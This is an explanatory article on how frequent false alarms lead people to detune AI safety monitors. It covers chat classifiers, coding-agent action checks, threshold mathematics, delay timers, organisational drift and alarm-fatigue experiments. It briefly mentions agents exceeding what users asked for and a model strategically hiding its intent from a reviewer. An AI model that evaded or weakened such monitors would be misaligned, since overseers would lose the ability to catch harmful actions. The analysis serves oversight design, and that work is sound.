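# How false alarms lead people to weaken AI safety monitors

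## What AI safety monitors do and how they get weakened

AI safety monitors are automated or human checks on an AI system's inputs, outputs and actions. A monitor can raise an alarm, block an action or pass a case to a person. Companies run monitors because training alone does not make a language model reliable. Some users ask for help with weapons or fraud, and some web pages contain hidden instructions for the model. An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools, for instance by running commands on a programmer's computer. Agents sometimes delete the wrong thing while carrying out a user's request.

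Monitors also stop harmless requests and interrupt ordinary work, and when real threats are rare, most of their alarms can be false. The people these alarms delay and annoy can often make the monitor raise fewer of all its alarms. It may then catch fewer real threats, and the people who rely on it may never find out.

### Four kinds of monitor

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, lists what a company can monitor in a running system: its inputs and outputs, its users' behaviour, the model's internal computations and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before answering). Possible responses range from logging an event to shutting the system down. Four arrangements are common in everyday products.

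Chat services mostly monitor prompts and answers with classifiers, which are models that score how likely a text is to be harmful. The AI company Anthropic uses classifiers to protect its model Claude against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its own refusals. In Anthropic's automated tests, the first version cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In the newer version, a probe that needs little compute checks Claude's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it works, in every exchange. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger classifier. When these systems raise a false alarm, someone with an innocent question gets a refusal.

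Agents can do damage when they run commands, so their actions need checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Fixed rules allow actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier before they run. The classifier starts with a fast filter, which is instructed to err on the side of blocking and either allows each action or flags it. A slower step then reasons about the flagged actions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way.

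OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar check at the edge of its sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent works freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. A separate reviewing agent judged the other 720 and refused 7.

According to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), the checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code read the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the commands' outputs. The Codex checker also receives shortened outputs and can run read-only queries. Anthropic withholds the outputs because they could contain hostile text, and accepts lower accuracy as a result. For example, if the user never named a particular job, its checker cannot determine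 whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

Human approval prompts are older and simpler. The agent stops and a person clicks yes or no. By default, Claude Code needs approval for every file write and every shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Some developers also make users confirm an agent's plan before it starts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*). OpenAI's Codex lets the user approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. With the session-wide option, the user sees fewer prompts but also checks less of what the agent is doing, so the approval dialogue itself offers a way to weaken the check.

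Some harm is visible only across many exchanges. A request to click a button on a website could come from a software tester or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers. To catch such cases, companies review whole sessions, or all of a user's activity, afterwards. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes how Anthropic does this. A model condenses each exchange to a few hundred tokens (roughly, words), then summarises hundreds of those summaries into a report on one user's activity and assigns it a level of harm. Staff read the reports that look bad, together with the exchanges they cite and a random sample of others. Because the review doesn't interrupt the user, a false alarm takes up the reviewer's time but usually not the user's. But the review can come too late to prevent the harm.

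AI control broadly means arranging such checks so that a model that misbehaves does limited harm. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities, takes the word "control" from engineering, where it means keeping a running system on course, often through feedback. It treats separately the harder case of a capable system that may try to undermine the checks on it. No single monitor is enough for that case. Trębacz and colleagues say that their reviewing agent does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent, and that other monitoring has to run beside it. Companies therefore use several layers of monitoring, so that one may catch what another misses. The drawback is that anyone who weakens one layer can assume the next will make up for it.

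### Counting the errors

Every decision about whether to raise an alarm has one of four outcomes. The table below shows them for the complete action check in Claude Code, with counts calculated from the rounded percentages Anthropic published. Anthropic ran the check on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, counted here as harmless, and on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

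| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | 43 (correct alarm) | 9 (miss) | 52 |
| Harmless action | 40 (false alarm) | 9,960 (correct silence) | 10,000 |
| Total | 83 | 9,969 | 10,052 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, which in this table is 40 of 10,000, or 0.4%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags, 43 of 52, or 83%. The miss rate is the remaining 17%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 43 of 83, or 52%. The base rate is the share of all cases the monitor checks that are harmful, 52 of 10,052, or about 0.5%.

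Only the false positive rate, recall and miss rate are real measurements. The base rate and precision result from combining two datasets, because Anthropic collected the 52 harmful actions separately, from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Harmful actions could be much rarer in ordinary use, and precision would then be much lower. The recall figure is also rough, because one more miss among the 52 cases would lower it by about two percentage points.

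Refusal and false alarm rates are hard to interpret without knowing what they are a percentage of. OpenAI's reviewing agent refused about 1% of the actions it saw, but 0.07% of all actions in the snapshot. If errors fall independently, a false positive rate of 0.4% per action gives a session of 200 harmless actions a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic also notes that false alarms add up over long tasks, so a block in Claude Code makes the agent look for another route instead of ending the session.

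Most automated monitors produce a score, and the threshold is the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. Raising the threshold means fewer alarms, correct ones included. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) states the choice as a small optimisation problem:

maximise R₁(t) subject to R₀(t) ≤ α

Here t is the threshold, R₁ is recall, R₀ is the false positive rate and α is the false-alarm budget, the highest false positive rate that the operator will accept. An operator who can put numbers on the benefit of a catch and the harm of a false alarm can weigh the two directly instead of setting a budget. The formula limits only the average false positive rate, so a monitor can stay within the budget and still raise a great many false alarms on one kind of work. The people who do that work then have the most reason to get rid of the monitor. The paper therefore mentions a stricter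 version, in which the false positive rate for every group of tasks has to stay within the budget.

### A quieter monitor and a better one

Raising a monitor's threshold or improving its detector can reduce false alarms, but raising the threshold also makes the monitor miss more harmful cases. In a made-up example, the scores of harmless cases form a bell curve around 0 and those of harmful cases form one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 1, the monitor flags 16% of harmless cases and misses 16% of harmful ones. Raising the threshold to 2 cuts false alarms to 2.3% but increases misses to 50%. If a better detector then raises the average score of harmful cases to 3, with the threshold still at 2, false alarms stay at 2.3% and misses fall back to 16%.

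A user cannot tell these two changes apart, because both reduce interruptions from 16% of harmless cases to 2.3%. The changes differ only in the harmful cases the monitor misses, and nobody sees those misses until someone tests for them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports what looks like a real improvement in the detector, with fewer refusals and more resistance to attack, at least against the attacks the testers tried. Anthropic's earlier system refused 0.38% of production traffic, while the new one refuses 0.05%. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got the model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

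The two steps of the Claude Code check are harder to classify. The fast filter alone flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of harmful ones. With the reasoning step added, false alarms fall to 0.4% and misses rise to 17%. Raising the filter's threshold would also reduce false alarms and increase misses. But if the scores followed the bell curves of the example above, raising the threshold until the filter flagged only 0.4% of harmless actions would have made it miss about 41% of harmful ones. On that assumption, which nobody has checked for this classifier, the reasoning step is a better detector that Anthropic set to raise few false alarms. Anthropic could have accepted more false alarms to catch more harmful actions.

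A lower miss rate alone doesn't prove that a monitor has become better at detection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes work with the safety firm Apollo Research, which attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. Engineers then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. More context should improve detection, but the post gives no false positive rate for the same change, and a lower threshold for flagging could also have produced the fall.

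### Forms of detuning

Detuning is any change that makes a monitor quieter at the cost of catching less. It takes several forms:

- A higher threshold: a chat service that blocked answers scoring above 0.5 starts to block only those above 0.8.
- A delay or a demand for repeated signals: the engineer on call gets a message only after three alarms within ten minutes.
- An exception or allow-rule: a programmer lets every command that begins with "python" run without review.
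- A downgrade from blocking to logging: a filter that used to stop outgoing customer data now lets it leave and records the event.
- A shutdown: a user sets the approval policy in Codex to "never", after which, as OpenAI puts it, "there is nothing to review".
- Alarms left on but ignored: a user approves the fortieth prompt of the afternoon without reading it.

Ignored alarms fit the definition only loosely, since the monitor still raises as many alarms as before. But in an approval prompt, the person is part of the check. After many harmless requests, people can develop approval fatigue, the habit of accepting requests without reading them. The check then catches less, but an audit of the settings would find nothing wrong because none of them have changed.

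Allow-rules differ greatly in how much they weaken a monitor. Python is a general programming language, so permission to run any Python command is close to permission to run anything, and Claude Code's auto mode sets such broad rules aside. A narrow rule, such as one for a tool that tidies the layout of code, weakens the monitor very little. Anthropic also invites organisations to list the repositories and domains they trust, so that the classifier stops blocking routine internal work. An accurate list reduces errors by giving the classifier correct information about its environment, but a list that is too generous weakens the monitor as any other exception would.

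A monitor can have a feature on the list even if nobody has weakened it. Claude Code requires repeated signals before it calls the user, either three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, but each blocked action stays blocked in the meantime. When one agent hands finished work back to another, the product's check attaches a warning instead of discarding the work. Anthropic designed both features that way from the start. Whether a setting counts as detuning depends on what the monitor caught before and after the change.

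### Open and silent detuning

Some reduction in a monitor's sensitivity is right, because a monitor that flagged everything would miss nothing but would overwhelm its reviewers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. In its model, reviewers tire with each request and drift towards approving everything, so the guard that escalates more often can be less safe. The safest rate is somewhere below escalating every action. The general argument is hard to dispute, since alerts don't help if nobody reads them. However, the result comes from modelling on scored data, without human subjects, and the safest rate depends on how fast real reviewers tire.

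It matters more whether the people who rely on the monitor know about the change and what the monitor now misses as a result. Detuning is open when someone records it, measures what the monitor now misses and tells those people, and silent when any of these steps is missing. Openness would become routine if organisations followed a guideline in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) to set and document how many false positives and false negatives they will tolerate, and to record how many occur.

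UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives a small example of the open kind. Its researchers built a monitor to detect AI models cheating in tests and revised it several times to reduce false positives. They then estimated its miss rate on cheating that people had found by hand, and told readers to treat the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Anthropic was similarly open in publishing the 17% miss rate in Claude Code, which lets readers decide whether that rate is good enough for the task.

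Silent detuning can involve the same technical change. For example, a programmer adds the Python rule to a settings file because the prompts are holding up a test run, then forgets about it. The security team still believes that a person or a monitor reviews every command, and sees the drop in alarms as good news.

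## Why rare threats make most alarms false

When harmful actions are rare, even a monitor with a very low false positive rate raises far more false alarms than correct ones. A hypothetical example shows why. It also shows that raising the alarm threshold makes the monitor miss more harmful actions, and why the people who raise the threshold seldom notice.

### A million actions a day

Suppose a monitor scores 1,000,000 agent actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. As with the better detector in the earlier example, the scores for harmless actions follow a bell curve (normal distribution) with a mean of 0, and the scores for harmful actions follow one with a mean of 3. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1.

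The operator starts with a threshold of 2.58, which gives a false positive rate of 0.5%. After users complain, the operator raises the threshold to 3.29, which cuts the rate to 0.05%.

| | Threshold 2.58 | Threshold 3.29 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | 5,000 | 500 |
| Harmful actions caught, of 10 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Harmful actions missed, of 10 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| False alarms for each catch | 750 | 130 |
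| Chance of a false alarm in a session of 100 harmless actions | 39% | 5% |

The probabilities in the last row hold only if errors are independent. Real false alarms tend to cluster because some kinds of work consistently look suspicious. Fewer than 39% of sessions would then have a false alarm, but someone such as a security researcher might trigger dozens.

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on the base rate p as well as on recall R₁ and the false positive rate R₀:

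precision = p·R₁ / (p·R₁ + (1 − p)·R₀)

When p is 10 in a million, precision is 0.13% at the lower threshold and 0.77% at the higher one. Recall hardly matters here. Even a monitor that caught all ten harmful actions would raise about 5,000 false alarms at a false positive rate of 0.5%, because that rate applies to the 999,990 harmless actions.

The operator also can't fix precision by adjusting the threshold alone. For half of the alarms to be correct, the threshold would have to rise to about 5.1, and the monitor would then catch only 2% of harmful actions, or roughly one every five days.

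A better detector has the same problem. On Anthropic's test data, 52% of the alarms from Claude Code's complete action check were correct. If only 10 in a million actions were harmful, the same check would raise about 480 false alarms for each harmful action it caught.

### The base-rate fallacy

People tend to overlook how common a threat is when they judge what an alarm means, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

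Axelsson applied this reasoning to software that detects break-ins on computer networks, which has much in common with an AI monitor. Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen users, one security officer with other duties, and 1,000,000 log records a day. The site has two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records. If ten records make one event, 2 of the day's 100,000 events are harmful.

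At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of alarms would be real if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% would be real if it caught 70% of them. At 1 in 1,000, there would be 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so at most 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson then compared the requirement with published test results. A few detectors came close to it, but several had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high.

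Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system more than the ability to recognise attacks does. Axelsson also believed that low precision would "teach" the officer to ignore every alarm, even if the officer had time to investigate them all.

Rare threats make most alarms false in other fields too. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes a detector for plastic explosives in luggage that caught 95% of bombs and flagged 5% of harmless bags. By one estimate, it would have raised 5 million false alarms for each real bomb. The paper also reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration once ordered collision-warning devices on airliners to be shut down because they distracted pilots and controllers so badly. Buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high detection rate without mentioning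 false alarms, and manufacturers supplied what they asked for. A monitor bought this way will raise more alarms than its users will tolerate from the start.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms from current agent monitors were for safe behaviour. That share would be higher wherever harmful behaviour is rarer than in the test data.

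### The price of a miss

A threshold can be right even when most of its alarms are false. If a miss is bad enough, 750 false alarms may be acceptable for each threat caught. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals in the 1950s, gives a rule for finding the best threshold once someone has put a number on how bad each kind of error is.

Take one action with score x. Its likelihood ratio L(x) is the height of the harmful curve at x divided by the height of the harmless curve, so it measures how much more typical the score is of harmful actions. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the action is harmful are the odds before anyone saw the score, p/(1 − p), multiplied by L(x). Raising an alarm is worthwhile when the expected cost of silence exceeds the expected cost of the alarm, that is, when

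p × L(x) × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Rearranged, the rule is to flag an action when

L(x) > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Swets and colleagues credit this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954). Their version also includes the benefits of correct decisions. The simpler form above includes them too if "cost of a miss" means how much worse a miss is than a catch, and "cost of a false alarm" means how much worse a false alarm is than correct silence.

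In the example, L(x) works out as e^(3x − 4.5). It is about 25 at the threshold of 2.58 and about 215 at 3.29. The prior odds against harm are 99,999 to 1. Dividing those odds by L(x) gives the price of a miss, in false alarms, at which each threshold would be the best one:

- Threshold 2.58: 99,999 / 25.2, or about 4,000 false alarms.
- Threshold 3.29: 99,999 / 215, or about 460 false alarms.

So when the operator raised the threshold to reduce complaints, the implied weight of a miss relative to a false alarm fell by almost nine-tenths, though nobody had stated either weight. If a false alarm takes a programmer one minute to handle, the operator went from treating a missed harmful action as equal to 67 hours of work to treating it as equal to less than 8. That may be reasonable for an agent that reformats files, but hardly for one that can delete a customer database.

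Both ratios apply only to an action that scores exactly at the threshold. Moving from the old threshold to the new one avoids 4,500 false alarms a day and adds about 2.8 misses, which is about 1,600 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. Anyone who thinks one miss is worse than 1,600 false alarms should prefer the old threshold.

The values a threshold implies may not be the reason anyone chose it. In *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, Kaivanto and Steel (2019) use the same method to work back from a threshold to the values that would justify it, but they treat the result as a reconstruction, since people also choose thresholds out of habit or convenience. Often the people in charge do not know what trade-off they have chosen. In *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, Herzog (2016) observes that medical decision makers are often unable or reluctant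 to state the ratio of benefits to harms behind a diagnostic threshold, or are unaware of it.

People's unstated thresholds for raising an alarm can differ widely. In a 1970s US Air Force study reviewed by Swets and colleagues, technicians at 17 bases examined the same 149 specimens of aircraft metal for cracks. 121 technicians used ultrasound and 133 used electrical currents. Some flagged almost none of the uncracked specimens, and others flagged nearly all of them. The bases also differed in how well their technicians could tell cracked metal from uncracked, but the spread in false alarms suggests that the technicians used very different thresholds, which nobody controlled.

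The calculation depends on the base rate, which for AI misuse is usually a guess. If 100 actions in a million were harmful instead of 10, the same two thresholds would imply that missing a harmful action is as bad as about 400 and 46 false alarms. A threshold that suits one setting can therefore be badly wrong in another. Kaivanto and Steel show this with tuberculosis, assuming a rather weak test and using an old estimate from doctors that a missed case is as bad as 400 false alarms. Where 50 people in 100,000 have the disease, the best threshold flags 1.6% of the healthy and catches only 14% of the sick. In Lusaka province in Zambia, where the figure was 870 in 100,000, the best threshold flags 78% of the healthy and catches 96% of the sick.

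Makers of HIV tests ignored this point, according to Swets and colleagues. They set thresholds for screening donated blood and left them unchanged when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, in groups whose infection rates ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. Similarly, if an AI company moves a classifier from a public chat service to an internal coding tool without changing the threshold, that threshold could be wrong for the rate of threats in the new setting.

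### When fewer alarms are better

When threats are rare enough, the best response to an alarm is to ignore it. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, calculated the best way to run a real intrusion detector if a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms. If fewer than about 7 sessions in 100 million are intrusions, staff should ignore every alarm. If more than 0.7% are, they should treat every session as an intrusion, whether or not it triggers an alarm. Between those rates, the detector is useful, and its best setting depends on the base rate. For a simulated Air Force network with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions, the best available setting caught 72% of intrusions at a false positive rate of 0.015%.

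The example monitor has a similar cut-off. At the lower threshold, it raises 750 false alarms for each threat it catches, so anyone who thinks a miss is less than 750 times as bad as a false alarm would do better to ignore it. Raising the threshold lowers the cut-off to 130, which gives people who put the ratio between 130 and 750 good reason to respond to alarms they would otherwise have had good reason to ignore.

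Limited staff time is another reason for the operator to choose the higher threshold. Suppose a team can read 1,000 alarms a day. If the lower threshold produces 5,000 alarms a day in no particular order, the team reads a fifth of them and finds 1.3 harmful actions on average. If the higher threshold produces 500, the team reads them all and finds 3.9, three times as many, even though the monitor is less sensitive.

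But the team could do better still by keeping the lower threshold and reading only the 1,000 highest-scoring alarms, which would include about 4.6 harmful actions. The other 4,000 alarms would stay on record in case someone later needed to trace an incident. This works when the team reviews actions afterward, but it doesn't help a user whose agent stops at every alarm, because each block interrupts the work even if no one reviews the alarm.

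### Delays and repeated signals

An operator can also reduce false alarms by requiring more than one signal. Suppose the monitor in the example scores every action twice, with independent error each time, and raises an alarm only if both scores exceed 2.58. A harmless action triggers an alarm with a probability of 0.5% × 0.5%, which gives 25 false alarms a day. A harmful action triggers one 44% of the time, so the monitor catches 4.4 of the ten harmful actions. With a single score and a threshold of 3.29, the monitor raises 500 false alarms and catches 3.9 harmful actions. Requiring two high scores does better on both measures because the second score adds new information.

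The gain disappears if the two errors are the same, because an action that exceeds the threshold once always exceeds it twice. The operator again gets 5,000 false alarms and 6.6 catches. Real monitors fall between the two extremes, probably closer to this one. A classifier that flags a harmless command as an attack because of its wording will probably flag it again when the agent retries it. Requiring three alarms would filter out isolated false alarms, but a security researcher whose ordinary work looks like hacking would keep triggering the monitor.

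Factories and refineries have long used this method, which they call a delay timer. An alarm sounds only after a measurement has stayed beyond its limit for several samples in a row. Adnan (2013), in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, calculated how long these timers delay an alarm after a real fault begins. The calculation assumes that samples are independent and that engineers know how the measurements behave with and without the fault. Adnan considers these assumptions somewhat restrictive, though not impractical.

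For a fault that continues until someone stops it, the average number of samples up to and including the alarm is

(1 − R₁ⁿ) / ((1 − R₁) × R₁ⁿ)

where n is the number of consecutive signals required and R₁ is the chance that any one sample exceeds the threshold. Applied to an agent that keeps taking harmful actions in the example, the formula gives these averages:

| | Threshold 2.58 | Threshold 3.29 |
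|---|---|---|
| One signal | 1.5 actions | 2.6 actions |
| Three signals in a row | 7 actions | 27 actions |

A higher threshold and a delay thus make each other worse. An operator who introduces them a few months apart, expecting a modest effect each time, could end up with an alarm that comes at the 27th harmful action instead of the second. Adnan also shows that a timer delays some alarms more than others, contrary to a common belief. A blatant fault that exceeds the threshold 99% of the time sets off a three-signal alarm after about three samples. Subtler faults take much longer, and they are the ones a person is least likely to notice unaided.

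These averages assume that the harm lasts long enough to trigger the alarm. Suppose an agent does its damage in four actions and then stops. At the lower threshold, a monitor that needs one signal raises an alarm during those four actions 99% of the time, while a monitor that needs three in a row does so 39% of the time. If a single command deletes the database, a rule that waits for further actions never gets a second signal. Fast physical harm leaves even less time to wait, as with the one-second delay before emergency braking in Uber's self-driving test car.

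Waiting for further signals therefore suits harm that builds up slowly and leaves independent traces, such as click fraud spread over many sessions. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies of this kind for computer networks, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. Waiting does much less harm if the monitor blocks each suspicious action in the meantime, as Claude Code does before it calls the user, because only the call is delayed.

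### How a threshold drifts

So far the operator has made one change, which could have been sensible. The theory of drift is about what happens next, and it starts with who bears the consequences of each kind of error.

False alarms affect the people who handle them immediately, 5,000 times a day in the example. Missed harmful actions mostly hurt other people, such as a customer whose data leaks or a colleague who inherits a damaged system. If a user counts only personal losses and regards a miss as no worse than 50 false alarms, the best threshold for that user catches just 15% of harmful actions. A careful, rational person who can change the setting could choose that threshold simply by leaving out the harm to others.

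Misses are also very hard to find. Axelsson points out that when attacks are rare, even a poor detector is almost always correct when it raises no alarm. At the lower threshold, about 3 in every million actions that raise no alarm are harmful, and at the higher one about 6. Someone who checked 1,000 of these actions at random every day would find one miss about every 300 days at the lower threshold and about every 160 days at the higher one. Showing that the miss rate had nearly doubled would take years of such checks.

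Most people instead wait for something to go wrong, but a lack of incidents is weak evidence too. Suppose one missed action in a thousand leads to damage that someone traces back to the monitor. Before the change, 90% of months would pass without such an incident, and afterwards 83% would. A quiet month is therefore nearly as likely after the change as before it. Yet the operator sees it as proof that the old threshold was needlessly strict, and is less likely to resist the next request for fewer alarms.

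The monitor's own records can also mislead an operator into raising the threshold again. After the change, the monitor reports 3.9 harmful actions a day instead of 6.6. An operator who takes reported cases for all cases will think that threats have become rarer. The formula for the best threshold is still correct, but the operator now uses a base rate that leaves out the monitor's misses, so the result is too high. If the operator still counts one miss as equal to 460 false alarms and enters 3.9 harmful actions a day, the threshold rises to 3.6 and catches fall to 2.7 a day. Repeating the step with each new count lowers catches until they settle at about 2 a day, even though ten harmful actions still take place every day.

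In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen describes a broader version of this process. He argues that people have a good deal of freedom in how they do their jobs and keep trying small variations. Management rewards the variations that save money, and workers prefer those that save effort. Over time, work moves towards the boundary of what is safe. Nobody can see exactly where that boundary is, so an ordinary variation may one day cross it.

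Rasmussen drew on court reports from disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. At Zeebrugge, people in ship design, harbour design, cargo handling, passenger management and scheduling each made choices that suited their own department, and none of them could see how the choices combined.

Several layers of protection can make this worse. Rasmussen argues that where other defences remain in place, breaching one of them "has no immediate, visible effect", so defences tend to decay under cost pressure. If two teams each run a copy of the example monitor, and the copies' errors are independent, both copies miss the same harmful action 11% of the time at the lower threshold. If one team raises its threshold and assumes the other won't, it expects joint misses to rise to 21%. If both teams raise their thresholds, joint misses rise to 38%, though neither team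 saw an immediate effect from its own change. Monitors that look for similar signs would have correlated errors, so joint misses would exceed 11% even at the lower threshold.

Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns could stop the movement permanently, because a campaign works only while it keeps pushing against the pressure to save money and effort. Rasmussen thought the most promising remedy was to make the boundary visible and let people learn to work close to it. That requires measurement, since "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." For a monitor, the boundary is a miss rate that someone has agreed to accept, and people can't see how close they are to it unless someone measures the current miss rate.

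This theory is weakest in its evidence about people. Rasmussen reasoned largely from accidents, and accident reports leave out organisations that faced the same pressures without drifting, or that drifted without an accident. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* simulates the argument on a computer and reproduces the movement towards the boundary in various scenarios. This shows that the argument is coherent, but because the simulation is built from Rasmussen's assumptions, it can't test whether real organisations meet them.

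False alarms may not lead a company to loosen its monitor. Complaints about them can lead it to build a better detector instead, and a frightening incident can lead it to lower a threshold it had raised. The theory gives reasons to expect pressure to raise the threshold, but no way to calculate how often or how quickly people give in to it. Raising a threshold is easier because it takes minutes, while building a better detector can take months, but that alone doesn't mean it is the more common response.

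When Axelsson wrote, the idea that low precision leads people to ignore alarms was an assumption. Nobody had tested this experimentally in intrusion detection, and the nearest evidence came from studies of power stations, paper mills and ships. Axelsson took those studies to suggest that most operators would stop trusting a device if half of its alarms were false, and called for research into what precision a security officer would tolerate.

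## Laboratory experiments on false alarms and human response

Psychologists were testing how people respond to unreliable alarms well before Axelsson asked what precision a security officer would tolerate. In a typical experiment, a volunteer works on a routine task while an alarm occasionally goes off. The experimenter varies how many of the alarms are false and keeps everything else the same, so the study can show that false alarms cause changes in behaviour. Most of these studies show people ignoring alarms. Only a few let people set the alarm threshold, as an operator does when detuning a monitor.

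### The cry-wolf effect

After many false alarms, people tend to respond more slowly to the next one or not at all. This is called the cry-wolf effect, a name associated with the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984). Breznitz threatened volunteers with an electric shock, called it off, and found weaker physical signs of fear when he threatened them again. Because he measured fear rather than action, later experimenters used alarms that people could answer or ignore.

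Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, varied the share of warnings that were true and measured how quickly people responded. People responded promptly when at least 39% were true, and slowly when only 25% were. They therefore tolerated more false alarms than Axelsson later expected most operators to.

People may also answer some alarms and ignore others. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) used alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, answering roughly a quarter when a quarter were true. The rest answered all alarms or none.

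Matching is right less often than an all-or-nothing policy if the person can't tell true alarms from false ones, even though it feels like a sensible compromise. Suppose 30% of alarms are true. Someone who ignores them all is right 70% of the time, while someone who answers 30% of them at random is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), because they answer many false alarms and miss many true ones.

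Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested matching again over a wider range, in four experiments with 256 participants. In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. The alarm caught 80% of bad containers and flagged 40% of good ones. The experimenters set precision at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% by changing how many containers were bad. Each student practised on 100 containers with feedback, learned the alarm's true error rates, and then judged 200 more.

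When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, most students answered nearly all of them. When 10% were true, students answered only about 16% in the second half of the test. In the three groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of alarms. Another 16 answered some and ignored others, usually answering somewhat more than probability matching would predict, and 3 answered nearly all of them. All-or-nothing responses were much more common than Bliss and colleagues had found.

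The scoring made it sensible to ignore the alarms. Students gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, whether a miss or a false alarm, and ignoring alarms left them more time for arithmetic. If they had lost more than 34 points for missing a bad container, answering every alarm would have scored higher on the alarm task than ignoring them all, even at 10% precision. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when a miss is no worse than a false alarm, but not that they would ignore a warning about a deleted database.

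The students in the first experiment also had no way to check an alarm. In the second, students could take time to check the underlying data, and the cry-wolf effect was much smaller. It stayed small in the third, where checking took more effort. In the fourth, students had an additional task, and the heavier workload changed how they dealt with alarms. A programmer facing an approval prompt can usually read the command, so their situation is closer to the second experiment than the first, but they may also be busy with other work, as students were in the fourth.

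None of these experiments tested a precision close to that of the example monitor in the previous section, where about one alarm in 750 was correct. The lowest precision that Manzey and colleagues tried was one in ten. These studies don't show whether people at much lower precision would stop looking at alarms altogether or would handle each one quickly because they expected to find nothing.

### Compliance and reliance

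An unreliable monitor can also affect what people do while it is silent. In 2001, the psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting on an alarm, from reliance, which means not acting while there is no alarm. A programmer complies by stopping to examine a flagged command, and relies on the monitor by leaving the agent to work unwatched while nothing is flagged.

In Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend on precision, and reliance on the share of silences that are correct, so false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a report that preceded their 2007 journal paper. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the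 gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the trials.

The experimenters divided the students into four groups. One had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. In the 80 trials that counted, the third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but added 32 false alarms, which gave it a precision of 56%. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The table shows how long students took to respond to a failure when the alarm correctly sounded, with the no-alarm group for comparison.

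| Group | Average response time |
|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.9 seconds |
| Perfect alarm | 0.4 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 1.7 seconds |
| Many misses | 0.4 seconds |

Students whose alarm gave many false alarms thus did worse than students who watched the gauge without an alarm. They were also less accurate at telling failures from normal readings. They probably double-checked the gauge before they responded, but they still wrongly accepted 35% of the false alarms.

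False alarms also reduced reliance, contrary to Meyer's prediction. Students in the false-alarm group steered worse than those with a perfect alarm even while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. Misses reduced reliance but left compliance unchanged. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more damage than misses. One explanation they offer is that people notice a false alarm at once but may notice a miss late or never.

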